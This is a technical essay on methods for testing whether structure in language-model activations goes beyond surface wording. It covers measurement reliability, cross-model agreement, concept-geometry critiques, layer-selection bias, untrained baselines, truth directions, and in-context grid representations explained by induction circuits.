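Letter changes are an imperfect measure of similarity of wording, but the value of 0.40 assumes they are perfect. *Köln* and *Cologne* are the same city to a model that has learned both names, and a shared token may matter more than a shared letter. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from what it should measure. If the surface measure has reliability $\rho$, its observed correlations are the true correlations multiplied by $\sqrt{\rho}$.

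With a reliability of 0.70, the corrected correlations of the surface with the model and with knowledge are 0.50/√0.70 = 0.60 and 0.70/√0.70 = 0.84. The partial correlation becomes

$$\frac{0.60-0.598\times0.837}{\sqrt{(1-0.357)(1-0.70)}}=0.23.$$

At a reliability of 0.58, it would be zero. Nearly half of the apparently private structure in this example came from wording that the surface measure missed.

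A poor measure of wording can even create the whole effect. If wording is the only thing the three matrices have in common, and each correlates 0.8 with the true similarity of wording, then every pair of matrices correlates 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the partial correlation is (0.64 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41) = 0.39. A researcher would report a substantial geometry beyond wording where none exists, and with enough items the result would be significant in a Mantel test.

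Noise in the other two matrices works in the opposite direction. Two measures with reliabilities $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ cannot be expected to correlate above

$$\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2},$$

even if the things they measure are identical. If the model matrix has a reliability of 0.9 and the knowledge matrix 0.4, this ceiling is 0.60, so an observed correlation of 0.60 would already mean perfect agreement. Noise in the knowledge matrix can therefore hide a real effect, while noise in the surface matrix can produce a false one.

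Reliability is easy to estimate for a measure based on samples. In a comparison of how models and people complete sentences, Picozzi split the human participants and the model's samples in half, and used the agreement between halves to correct the similarity between model and human. The corrected similarity was 0.82–0.85 across six model sizes.

The reliability of surface measures is harder to estimate. A count of letter changes gives the same answer every time, so repeating it doesn't test how well it matches the similarity that affects the model. One option is to correlate two different measures, such as shared words and shared character sequences. If they are equally good and their errors are independent, the correlation equals their reliability. Shared errors make the estimate too high. Reporting the reliability at which the partial correlation would fall to zero also helps readers judge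 whether their doubts about the measure are enough to overturn the result.

### Eight models and 5,000 nouns

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) used similarity analysis to measure how much of a model's internal arrangement of words they could recover from its answers alone. They collected more than 17.5 million answers from eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns in two tasks.

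In the forced-choice task, the model saw a noun with 16 candidates and chose the two most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 trials, enough to show it with every other noun once. In free association, the model gave five words in response to a noun, and repeated this 126 times. Two nouns counted as similar if they drew similar responses.

To build the model matrix, Schiekiera and colleagues took each noun's activations from four kinds of context: 50 ordinary sentences, a question about the word's meaning, and the instructions for each task. They subtracted the average activation over all nouns before computing cosine similarities, because activations tend to share a large component that makes every pair look alike. They also left out layer 0. The correlations below are over 500,000 sampled pairs, averaged over models, layers and contexts.

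| Compared with the model's activations | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models, averaged | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The gap between the two tasks is partly due to noise in the free-association similarities. Any word can be a response, so even related nouns often have few responses in common. Reducing the free-association counts to their main patterns improved the match with the activations, while the forced-choice result hardly changed. The 0.18 therefore doesn't show that free association draws on different knowledge.

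Schiekiera and colleagues then used regression to test whether behaviour adds anything to the baselines. They fitted it on pairs from 4,000 nouns and tested it on all 499,500 pairs from the remaining 1,000. FastText, BERT and the other models together gave an R² of 0.569. Adding forced choice raised this by 0.022, and adding free association instead raised it by 0.002. Adding both gave an R² of 0.587, slightly less than adding forced choice alone, which can happen when a regression is tested on new words.

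The gain from forced choice is small and depends on the preprocessing. When the average activation was not subtracted, the gain shrank to 0.004, though it stayed positive for every model. Other evidence that the choices differ between models is much stronger. A classifier given only a noun's similarities to 1,000 others in one model's forced choices identified the model, out of eight, with 99.96% accuracy. With free associations, its accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

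The main baseline consists of activations from other models, so neither result measures private geometry in the sense used here. Agreement with those models accounts for nearly all of the 0.569 (0.74² ≈ 0.55), and that agreement includes anything all eight models build in the same way. The gain of 0.022 reflects only what is peculiar to one model.

The comparison with FastText comes closer to testing claim B, that fixed word associations do not predict the geometry. The correlation of 0.20, or 4% of the variance, may overstate how private the activations are, because cosine similarity gives each of FastText's 300 dimensions a fixed weight. Barenholtz let a regression choose the weights and recovered about half the variance in places' coordinates from static vectors. A fairer test would learn a map from static vectors to activations on some nouns, then use it to predict activations for other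 nouns and compare the distances between them with the real distances. Schiekiera and colleagues also had no separate surface matrix for spelling or token count, which may matter for nouns that share a fragment.

### What agreement between models shows

If many models arrange the same texts in the same way, it is tempting to conclude that the arrangement reflects something they have all worked out. Picozzi studied this kind of agreement in ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including some that are not transformers. The study's main measure uses the models' predictions instead of their activations. If $p_i(a)$ is the probability that token $a$ comes next after text $i$, the distance between two texts is

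$$d_{ij}=2\arccos\sum_a\sqrt{p_i(a)\,p_j(a)}.$$

The distance between two predictions is zero if they are identical and π if they have no token in common. Rescaling the hidden layers doesn't affect it as long as the outputs stay the same.

On 200 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, the prediction matrices of different models had an average rank correlation of 0.88. The average for activation matrices was 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last. Picozzi then partialled out two matrices describing the text, one at a time. One was based on short character sequences, and the other on the predictions of a model that only counts which tokens follow the last few in a corpus. At least 98% of the agreement remained in each case.

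The 98% figure applies to predictions and doesn't imply a similar figure for activations. It is also weaker evidence than it appears, because partialling out the surface matrix removes little from a correlation that is already close to 1. If both models' matrices correlated 0.35 with the surface matrix, the partial correlation would be (0.88 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.12) = 0.86, still 98% of the original. Averaged static vectors would have been a harder control because they capture the relation between *hound* and *dog*, which neither description does.

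The agreement that remains may not concern meaning either. Picozzi averaged the models' matrices into a consensus and compared it with distances from a sentence encoder, a small network trained to place sentences with similar meanings together. The correlation was only 0.04 on the Wikipedia texts. It was 0.44 on 120 factual prompts whose next token is the answer, but those prompts covered just eight relations, and prompts about the same relation share a template. The surface matrix correlated 0.61 with the consensus. Partialling it out reduced the correlation with meaning from 0.44 to 0.23, with a 95% interval of 0.16–0.32. The surface correlation was still 0.52 after partialling out meaning, so wording was the stronger influence.

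These figures imply that the surface and meaning matrices correlate at about 0.45, so we can calculate how an unreliable surface measure would affect the result. If the measure's reliability is 0.8, the 0.23 falls to roughly 0.15, and if its reliability is about 0.63, the 0.23 falls to zero. The sentence encoder may also respond to shared templates in ways that a comparison of character sequences doesn't detect. There is therefore evidence for meaning beyond wording, but it is not secure.

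Models can agree without having built anything, because they read the same inputs. Prompts from one template will tend to have similar activations in every model, and some of this agreement should already exist between untrained networks. Picozzi's analysis of agreement makes the problem explicit. Treat each model's matrix as a common reference, such as true knowledge, plus a deviation. If the reference has variance $v_S$, the deviations have variance $v_e$ and are unrelated to the reference, and a share $\gamma$ of the deviation is common to both models, then

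$$\text{agreement}=\frac{v_S+\gamma v_e}{v_S+v_e}.$$

With equal variances and independent deviations, the agreement is 0.5. If the models share 80% of their deviation, perhaps because both respond to length in the same way, the agreement rises to 0.9 without any increase in knowledge. If there is no knowledge, the agreement equals $\gamma$.

Shared training text has a similar effect. Picozzi trained three types of network, each in two sizes, on eight pairs of artificial languages. The languages in each pair had the same token frequencies but different rules for what follows each context. The networks' prediction geometry followed the language almost exactly and hardly depended on the type of network. Any two models that predict the same text accurately must have similar prediction matrices, and Picozzi proves a bound on how much they can differ. Agreement therefore shows that models have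 learned from the same source, but not whether they stored word associations or compute the arrangement as they read. This limit also applies when different models agree on the directions that separate true from false statements.

Comparing language models with a model trained without text gives better evidence. Picozzi averaged the distance matrices of two language models' last-layer activations for 100 concrete concepts and compared the result with DINOv2, an image model. The correlation was 0.39, and 84% of it remained after controlling for how often the concepts' names occur together. Shared text cannot explain this agreement, because DINOv2 was trained only on images. But photographs and text both reflect which things are found together in the world, such as cups and tables or sharks and water. Static word vectors might therefore match the image model nearly as well, and co-occurrence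 counts are a noisy measure of the associations stored in those vectors.

### Geometry that random concepts also show

Some arrangements appear regardless of the data. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) reports two patterns in unembedding vectors, which a model compares with its final activation to score each possible next token. The vectors for a set of categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, form the corners of a polytope, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron. In a hierarchy, the step from a broad concept to a narrower one is at right angles to the vector for the broad concept, so moving from *animal* to *mammal* leaves the "animal" component unchanged. Park and colleagues tested their theory on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by category.

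In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on five invented categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated objects. These categories also formed polytopes, and their plots showed the same right angles. The plots for animals also showed right angles after random numbers replaced Gemma's trained vectors.

A polytope formed by category vectors is no evidence that the model represents categories. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Gemma 2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so five categories would form a polytope with five corners unless something forced them into a lower-dimensional space.

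The right angles need more careful interpretation because, as Golechha and colleagues point out, random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically within about 0.02 of zero. Park and colleagues also "whiten" the vectors, which rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction and pushes them further towards right angles. But perpendicular concept vectors do not by themselves produce the reported pattern, in which the vector $p$ for a parent concept is perpendicular to the step $c-p$ to its child $c$. If $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $p$ and $c-p$ is −0.71, not zero.

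The right angle between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent difference arises because the parent's word list includes the child's. Suppose six words have vectors of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another. Let the parent $p$ be the average of *dog*, *sandwich*, *running*, *France*, *scientist* and *diamond*, and the child $c$ the average of the first three. Then $p\cdot p = 6/36 = 1/6$ and $p\cdot c = 3\times\frac16\times\frac13 = 1/6$, so $p\cdot(c-p)=0$. The angle is exactly 90 degrees even though these parent and child concepts are meaningless.

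Park replied in the comments on *The geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language models*, an earlier version of the critique. He agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and described three new ones. With a randomly chosen parent, the right angle disappeared, so high dimensionality alone doesn't explain it. When he shuffled the vectors among the words, the right angle remained because the word lists overlap. When he then split the words during estimation to remove that overlap, the shuffled vectors no longer gave a right angle, but the original ones still did. He also disputed a plot in the critique that seemed to show *sadness* and *joy* at right angles. When he estimated both vectors, their cosine was 0.22, and the cosine between *sadness* and the difference between the two vectors was 0.68.

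The reply answers the criticism of the hierarchy result but not of the polytopes. Park offered no comparable baseline for the polytopes and argued that the contribution was giving concept vectors a meaningful length. That argument may have some merit. A reader who repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also found polytopes, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. The corners' distance from the centre, compared with random sets of the same size, would be a better measure than the shape.

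Passing these controls shows only that the hierarchy pattern depends on which words belong together. Nava and Wyart applied Park and colleagues' test to vectors built only from a formula in which co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance in WordNet. As in Gemma, the steps from parent to child were almost at right angles to the parent, while randomly assigned parents gave clearly different angles. Some of this may still come from overlapping word lists. Nava and Wyart estimated each concept from an independently chosen 70% of its words, so about half of a child's words (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) were in both its own sample and its parent's. Even without the overlap, word associations could explain the pattern, so it doesn't support claim B.

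## Finding where in the network the arrangement appears

In a layer sweep, researchers repeat the earlier tests at every layer to find where an arrangement appears. An arrangement that is present at layer 0 came with the token embeddings. If it is missing at layer 0 but strong in the middle of the network, the layers in between must have produced it at that position. A sweep alone cannot show whether those layers computed something new or copied a word from elsewhere in the sentence.

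### What layer 0 tests depends on the reading position

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) studied pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." A layer-0 comparison tests different things depending on the position where the researcher reads the activation.

| Activation read at | Difference between the sentences at layer 0 | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
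| The full stop | Exactly zero | Nothing about the wording |
| The last word | Embedding of *star* minus embedding of *planet* | That word only |
| Average of all six tokens | The same difference, divided by six | All the words, without their order |

The difference at the full stop is zero because both sentences have the same token there. Only the average works as a text-only baseline for the whole sentence.

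Vicidomini tested sentences without the full stop, so that the last token belongs to the word that differs. The AUC for telling true sentences from false ones at layer 0 then averaged 0.534 over six models. With the full stop, the sentences all tie at layer 0, and the AUC is 0.500 because ties count as half. The lexical signal is weak because an answer such as *French* makes some sentences true and others false.

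At higher layers, the full stop also affected how much a probe using the whole activation outperformed a single direction. The average lead was 0.094 with the full stop, which suggested that truth takes up more than one direction, but only 0.016 without it. Vicidomini attributes the difference to the identity of the last word, which the main direction had come to represent.

A sweep should cover the whole depth of the network, because signals are strongest at different layers. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) looked for social bias revealed by particular words. In five of eight combinations of model and type of bias, the best layer for detecting it was the first or second. Near the output, activations may mainly reflect the next token. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on artificial languages and found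 that grouping by the correct next token was generally strongest near the output, while similarities between the inputs could remain visible in earlier layers.

### Correcting for the choice of layer

When researchers pick the best-scoring of many layers, its score is high partly by chance. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this effect in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on separate data rather than on the test data typically lowered the best score by 0.034, and by 0.191 in the most extreme case. In nine of 36 cases, a middle layer beat the output only when the layer was chosen on the test data.

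Another solution is to include the search across layers in the permutation test. Vicidomini did this with 45 pairs about well-known facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the best layer had an AUC of 0.938. The test randomly swapped which sentence in each pair counted as true, repeated the search and recorded the highest AUC. Over 200 repetitions, the highest AUC averaged 0.588 and was below 0.664 in 95% of them. The chance level for this search is therefore about 0.59, not 0.5, and the real result is far above it.

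Each shuffle needs to repeat the search for the best layer. In simulations with eight candidate analyses and no real effect, *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) found a significant result 24% of the time when the analysis was chosen before shuffling, compared with 4% when each shuffle repeated the search. For comparisons between two models, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends using the same shuffle at every layer. This preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, which affects how high the best score can get by chance.

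The problem grows when researchers also search within layers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) measured how well distances between Mistral-7B's activations for prompts describing 169 demographic groups correlated with differences between the groups' answers to Pew surveys. Each of the model's 32 layers has 32 attention heads, which are separate parts of the attention step, so there were 1,024 heads to search. Robbani repeatedly shuffled the groups' names and recorded the best head's correlation each time. The 95th percentile of these correlations was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. With the correct names, the best head for groups defined by race and religion had a correlation of 0.45. This fell to 0.21–0.32 when Robbani chose the head on some of the data and tested it on the rest.

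The peak can also come later than the layer where the arrangement first appears, so *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) reports an onset, the first layer at which a signal passes a threshold and stays above it. The onset can be biased too, and the study cites work that recommends statistical change-point detection instead.

### Comparing with an untrained network

An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. Its activations still have a geometry, because multiplying vectors by a large random matrix roughly preserves the distances between them. Prompts that share tokens therefore tend to stay close together. If an arrangement is just as strong in the untrained network, it is no evidence that the model learned anything.

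*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three models for small sets of dimensions that pick out a concept. With chance at 0.5, the average score was 0.76–0.84 in the trained models and 0.60–0.68 in untrained copies. Between a third and a half of the rise above chance therefore required no training. The study attributes this to similarity between input embeddings, though searching over many dimensions may also have contributed.

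If the control randomises the embeddings as well as the layers above them, *hound* is no closer to *dog* than to *bank*, so only shared tokens and their positions can produce structure. This version is a control for claim A, about surface overlap. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) instead keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers above them. Word associations stored in the embeddings can then pass through the network, so the comparison is relevant to claim B.

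Agreement between models also needs to be checked against untrained networks. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measured the overlap in local geometry between different networks. The overlap averaged about 0.54 between untrained networks from different families, but was only 0.09–0.28 between trained and untrained networks. The geometry of different networks can therefore overlap before they learn anything, although training replaces much of the structure they start with.

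A trained network may score higher than an untrained one only because it copies its input better. An untrained network with small random weights spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so each word contributes only a little to the activation at the last position. A trained network can attend to one word and copy it there almost intact.

### Truth directions for 33 relations

Vicidomini's main result is about how models arrange different kinds of fact. The facts come from the CounterFact dataset and are sorted into 33 relations, such as mother tongue, manufacturer and continent. For each relation, Vicidomini took 60 pairs of sentences that differ only in the answer and ran them through 14 open models with up to about 3 billion parameters.

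1. At the layer where truth is easiest to read, usually near the middle, subtract the activation at the full stop of the false sentence from that of the true one. This gives a difference $d_i$ for each pair.
2. Find the direction $v$ of length 1 that captures most of the differences, by maximising $\sum_i (d_i\cdot v)^2$. This is the relation's truth direction.
3. Calculate the cosine between the truth directions of every two relations, which gives 33 × 32 / 2 = 528 values.
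4. Compare these values between models with a Mantel test, and divide the correlation by the ceiling that the two models' reliability allows.

To estimate reliability, Vicidomini repeated the analysis with four samples of sentences per model. The main results use only relations for which the direction separates true from false sentences with an AUC above 0.6. Between 13 and 29 relations met this threshold, depending on the model. With only those relations included, each model's matrices from different samples correlated at 0.76–0.92.

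The correlation was positive for all 91 pairs of models and significant for 90 of them. After correction for reliability, the correlations averaged 0.798 and ranged from 0.49 to 0.98. The average ceiling was about 0.87, so the uncorrected mean must have been about 0.69. Correlations were slightly higher between models from the same family (0.861) than between models from different families (0.786). Learning from a shared teacher model does not seem to explain the agreement, because two models trained from scratch correlated with the rest at least as strongly as models that had learned from a larger one.

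At the second block, agreement averaged 0.027 over the 55 pairs of models. At layer 0, all 528 cosines were exactly 1, so the relations had no arrangement. Vicidomini concludes that the network's layers build the arrangement and that it is not lexical.

### Why the full stop does not rule out word identity

The layer-0 result was guaranteed because every sentence ends in the same token, so every difference $d_i$ is zero and no direction is better than any other. The 33 identical directions are presumably what the software returns by default when all its inputs are zero. The control shows that whatever separates the sentences at higher layers moved to the full stop from earlier positions, but it doesn't show what kind of information moved.

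The result at the second block is also uninformative, because a model's matrix hardly correlated with itself across samples, with averages between −0.04 and 0.12. Two models cannot be expected to agree when neither measurement is repeatable. Unstable signs may partly explain the low correlations. Step 2 finds a line but does not determine which end is "true", and in an earlier version of the analysis the signs of some directions flipped between samples, which made the results unstable. Repeating the comparison while ignoring the signs would show whether the lines themselves are stable at this depth.

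The full stop follows the answer, so attention could copy the answer's identity to it. The difference for a pair would then be roughly a copy of *French* minus *Dutch*. The formula in step 2 would pick up such differences as readily as differences in truth, because reversing any $d_i$ leaves the sum unchanged. Vicidomini proves that the line is the same whichever sentence in each pair is true.

Copied words would also produce an arrangement that models share. The relations "mother tongue", "languages spoken" and "official language" all have languages as answers, so their directions would be similar, while the direction for "manufacturer" would differ. Any model in which related words have related vectors would show this pattern.

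There is good evidence that the directions are not purely lexical. They separate true from false sentences, which the answer words alone barely do. But the arrangement could still come from the lexical part. Suppose each direction combines 0.8 of a truth component shared by all relations with 0.6 of a word component at right angles to it. The cosine between two relations is then

$$0.64 + 0.36\times(\text{cosine between their word components}).$$

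Two relations with the same answer words would have a cosine of 1, and two with unrelated answers would have a cosine of 0.64. All 33 directions would detect truth, but the 528 cosines would differ only because of the words. The constant 0.64 doesn't affect a correlation between models, so the correlation would measure only how well the models agree about the words.

Vicidomini also reports, as a sign of robustness, that the arrangement of relations is similar with and without the full stop. The two arrangements correlate at 0.775, even though leaving out the full stop turns the overall truth direction by about 62 degrees (a cosine of 0.474). That correlation is about as high as those between repeated measurements on all 33 relations, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.87. Without the full stop, however, the answer's identity is certainly part of the difference. We would expect the arrangement to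 hardly change if word identity shaped it in both cases, though a real arrangement of truth directions could also survive the change.

The missing comparison is the same matrix built from static vectors of the answer words. A researcher would subtract the GloVe vectors of the two answers in each pair, apply steps 2 and 3, and fix the signs in the same way. They could then correlate the 528 cosines with each model's and partial them out of the agreement between models. If agreement remained high, that would support claim B. A useful second baseline would be a network with trained embeddings and random layers above them, since it can pass information about the answer words to the full stop but has not been trained to evaluate them.

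Robbani made this kind of comparison for the demographic groups. A matrix based on the wording of the group descriptions correlated 0.21–0.64 with the survey differences, so wording was a concern. After partialling out wording, the correlation for one attention head was still 0.35–0.59 for five of the six types of group. The largest drop, from 0.67 to 0.35, was for education and income, whose labels have a natural order.

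*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) also uses static vectors for comparison. The study placed about 300 words at the end of short prompts such as "Thinking of the conceptual category of". Language models agreed with one another much more on these prompts than on scrambled ones, and also much more than they agreed with Word2Vec and GloVe. The gap widened through the layers. This is better evidence than a layer-0 control at a shared token. But language models may agree more with one another because they have learned richer word associations than static vectors hold, and the paper does not report how much agreement remains after partialling out the static vectors.

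### What is built at a word and what context carries in

Another way to deal with word identity is to keep the word the same while its grammatical class varies. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 78 word forms that occur as both noun and verb, such as *walk* in "a walk" and "to walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. Each occurs at least ten times per class in a collection of 41,095 sentences. They read the activation at the word in six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

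For each word $i$ in each class $c$, they averaged the activations and split the result into four parts:

$$M(i,c)=\mu+\alpha(i)+\beta(c)+\gamma(i,c).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha$ is the part a word keeps in both classes, $\beta$ is the part all words in a class share, and the interaction $\gamma$ is the remainder. Suppose that on one coordinate *walk* averages 3 as a noun and 7 as a verb, while *run* averages 3 in both classes. The overall average is 4, and *walk* and verbs each average 1 above it, so the sum predicts 6 for *walk* as a verb. The actual value is 7, so the interaction is 1.

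The interaction made up less than 1% of this word-by-class structure at layer 0 and 5–24% at the deepest layer. The near-zero start is again mostly by construction, because a word has the same embedding in both classes apart from differences such as capital letters. But here, for the same reason, the word's static embedding also can't explain the later rise.

The neighbouring words could still produce the interaction. If *walk* as a noun often follows *long* and *run* as a noun often follows *first*, traces of those words would look like an interaction. Houghton and colleagues therefore trained a linear map at each layer to predict the activation at a word from the activation at the token before it, $h_t\approx Wh_{t-1}$. They trained it only on words outside the study, so it could learn how context generally carries over to the next token but nothing about *walk*. They then applied it to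 the tokens before the study's words and calculated the interaction in its predictions.

At the deepest layer, the squared cosine between the predicted and actual interactions was 0.08–0.21. Houghton and colleagues count this as the share from context and the remaining 0.79–0.92 as built at the word. When they compared each word's interaction with the prediction for a different word, the squared cosine was zero, so the map's predictions contain information specific to each word's context. A nonlinear map changed the shares by at most 0.03. In one family of models, the share from context was larger at shallower layers, reaching 0.44 a quarter of the way up the network.

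These shares describe only the interaction, which accounts for 2–8% of the variation between tokens, compared with 19–38% for the word and 56–72% for the particular context. The share labeled "built at the word" also includes anything the map misses. For example, attention can fetch information from several words back that is no longer easy to read at the preceding token, and the result would count as built at the word.

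Some interaction may also arise even if the model has learned nothing about *walk* as a verb. Houghton and colleagues trained small nonlinear networks on artificial languages in which the effects of word and class add up. They detected an interaction in 45% of the networks, compared with the 5% expected from false alarms, though the interaction was very small. Running untrained copies of the six language models would show how much interaction the architecture produces by itself.

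To adapt the carry-over map to the truth directions, a researcher could train a map on unrelated sentences to predict the activation at the full stop from the embedding of the last word, then apply it to the CounterFact pairs. The input should be the embedding because the answer's activation at a middle layer may already reflect whether the sentence is true. The predicted differences would show the arrangement that copying the answer produces.

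### Joining the pieces of a name

Names raise a related problem because most have several tokens. Suppose a model splits *Vienna* into *Vi* and *enna*. At layer 0, the last position contains only *enna*, which carries little information about Austria. A few layers later, a probe at the same position may locate the city. The model may only have joined the pieces and retrieved associations that a single vector for *Vienna* would have held from the start, so the probe's success doesn't by itself show that the model constructed the geography.

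This joining is called detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the model received as "Libert" and "arian".

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured how quickly a model joins the pieces of a split word. They took words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token and split them artificially, such as *poor* into *po* and *or*. Joining succeeds if the activation at the last piece ends up close to that of the intact word. They then copied parts of the activations from a successful split into a failed one. Replacing only the output of the second block's attention step closed 53% of the gap to the successful word. In a comparable test on ordinary two-word phrases, the same replacement had about an eighth as much effect.

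80% of the gap had closed after the third block for words in two pieces, and after the seventh for words in six. Across twelve models, the process took 1–5 layers in models that encode position by rotation, as Llama does, and 5–10 in models with a learned vector for each position. An arrangement that appears within this range may reflect only the joining of pieces into words. The exact depths may differ for real names, because most have no single-token version that Busigin and Pinter could compare them with.

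A name can be split into several tokens, and the last token's input embedding represents only one of them. Averaging the input embeddings of all the name's tokens controls for this. If the average predicts latitude as well as a middle layer does, the improvement across layers at the last token shows only that the model has combined information from the name's tokens there. For Barenholtz's place names, the averages explained somewhat more than half the variance, while Llama-2's later layers explained 88%, so combining the tokens' information does not account for the whole improvement.

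However, the average does not control for retrieval. It loses the order of the pieces, and the embeddings of *Vi* and *enna* may contain little of what the model has stored about Vienna. Vectors trained on whole names, such as Wikipedia2Vec's entity vectors, are a better baseline for retrieval. Repeating the sweep with single-token names also helps, because any rise in accuracy then cannot come from joining pieces of a word. In Gurnee and Tegmark's sweep, accuracy kept rising through the first half of Llama-2's layers, well beyond the seventh block. Joining alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, but the later layers could still be retrieving fixed associations with the completed name.

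## A worked dispute: word grids given only in the prompt

A researcher can rule out fixed word associations as the source of a map by placing unrelated words at random on a grid and giving the layout only in the prompt. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about what a model does with such a prompt.

### A grid appears in the activations

Core Francisco Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 words such as *apple*, *bird*, *sand* and *math* at random on a 4×4 grid. They then took a random walk, moving at each step to a horizontal or vertical neighbour and writing down its word. The prompt is just the resulting list of up to about 1,400 words, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera...", with no mention of a grid.

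After each word, the model predicts the next one. Its accuracy is the total probability it gives to the current word's neighbours on the grid. A word has three neighbours on average, so guessing at random among the 16 words would score about 0.19. Llama-3.1-8B reaches about 0.90 after roughly a thousand words.

To see how the model arranges the words, Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over its occurrences in the last 50 tokens. They plotted the averages on their first two principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. As the prompt grew longer, the plot came to resemble the grid, or a ring when the words had been placed on one. In one ring prompt, *apple* and *orange* were close together at layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, as they were on the ring.

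Their measure of the match is the Dirichlet energy. If $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 when words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, the energy is

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2.$$

Low energy means neighbours are close together. The energy would be zero if every word had the same vector, so researchers often divide it by the same sum over all pairs.

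The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to make predictions. The timing is weak evidence for this, because a single process could lower the energy and raise accuracy at different speeds.

They also tried words that already have a geometry, placing the seven weekdays around a ring in random order. The first two components kept the calendar order, and the third and fourth showed the new ring. The model still learned to follow the new order in its predictions. A distance matrix would mostly reflect the calendar here, so it could miss the arrangement that matters for the task.

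### Predicting the next word by copying

In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) argues that the model can do this task without a grid. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Suppose *bird* followed *apple* early in the prompt, and *apple* has just appeared again.

1. At every position, a previous-token head copies information about the token before it. The activation at *bird* therefore records that *apple* came before.
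2. At the new *apple*, an induction head attends to earlier positions that record *apple* as the previous token. It finds *bird* and raises the probability of *bird* as the next word.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer, attention-only network, though the mechanism is more complex in larger models. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so any successor the circuit copies is a valid answer.

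Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it. Their ideal copier is right whenever the current word has appeared before. If each of $n$ words is equally likely at every step, the chance of this after $l$ words is

$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l.$$

With 16 words, that is already 96% after 50 words, far sooner than Llama reaches that level. But this shows only that Llama does not copy perfectly after one example. A circuit that copies a pair only after it has appeared many times would also improve slowly. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which uses word grids to compare model designs, treats such curves as showing when copying becomes possible.

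Arditi tested the proposal by zeroing the outputs of the highest-ranked previous-token heads and induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B. To rank them, he ran the model on random sequences of 32 tokens repeated once and scored all 1,024 heads on each attention pattern. A previous-token head attends one position back. In the second half of the sequence, an induction head attends 31 positions back, to the token that followed the current one the first time.

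| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still clear |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

Without the top induction heads, the model keeps the grid but loses more than half its accuracy. The grid is therefore not enough to produce the right predictions. But the model may still use it, since the induction heads could be what reads it.

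### How averaging neighbours makes a square

Arditi also traces the grid to a previous-token head, which adds information about the preceding word to each activation. The preceding word in a random walk is always a neighbour, so a word's activation, averaged over many occurrences, contains its own vector plus roughly the average of its neighbours' vectors.

Four words on a ring are enough to show the effect. Let their vectors $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. Every squared distance is then $1^2+1^2=2$, so the vectors contain no trace of the ring. Now add to each vector the mean of its two neighbours:

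$$a'=a+\tfrac12(b+d),\quad b'=b+\tfrac12(a+c),\quad c'=c+\tfrac12(b+d),\quad d'=d+\tfrac12(a+c).$$

For the neighbours $a'$ and $b'$, the difference is

$$a'-b'=\tfrac12a-\tfrac12b-\tfrac12c+\tfrac12d,$$

and its squared length is $4\times\frac14=1$. For the opposite words $a'$ and $c'$, the neighbours' contributions cancel. The difference is $a-c$, and the squared distance is still 2. The four sides therefore have length 1 and the diagonals have length √2, which makes an exact square. The Dirichlet energy has halved from 16 to 8, and as a share of the sum over all pairs it has fallen from 2/3 to 1/2.

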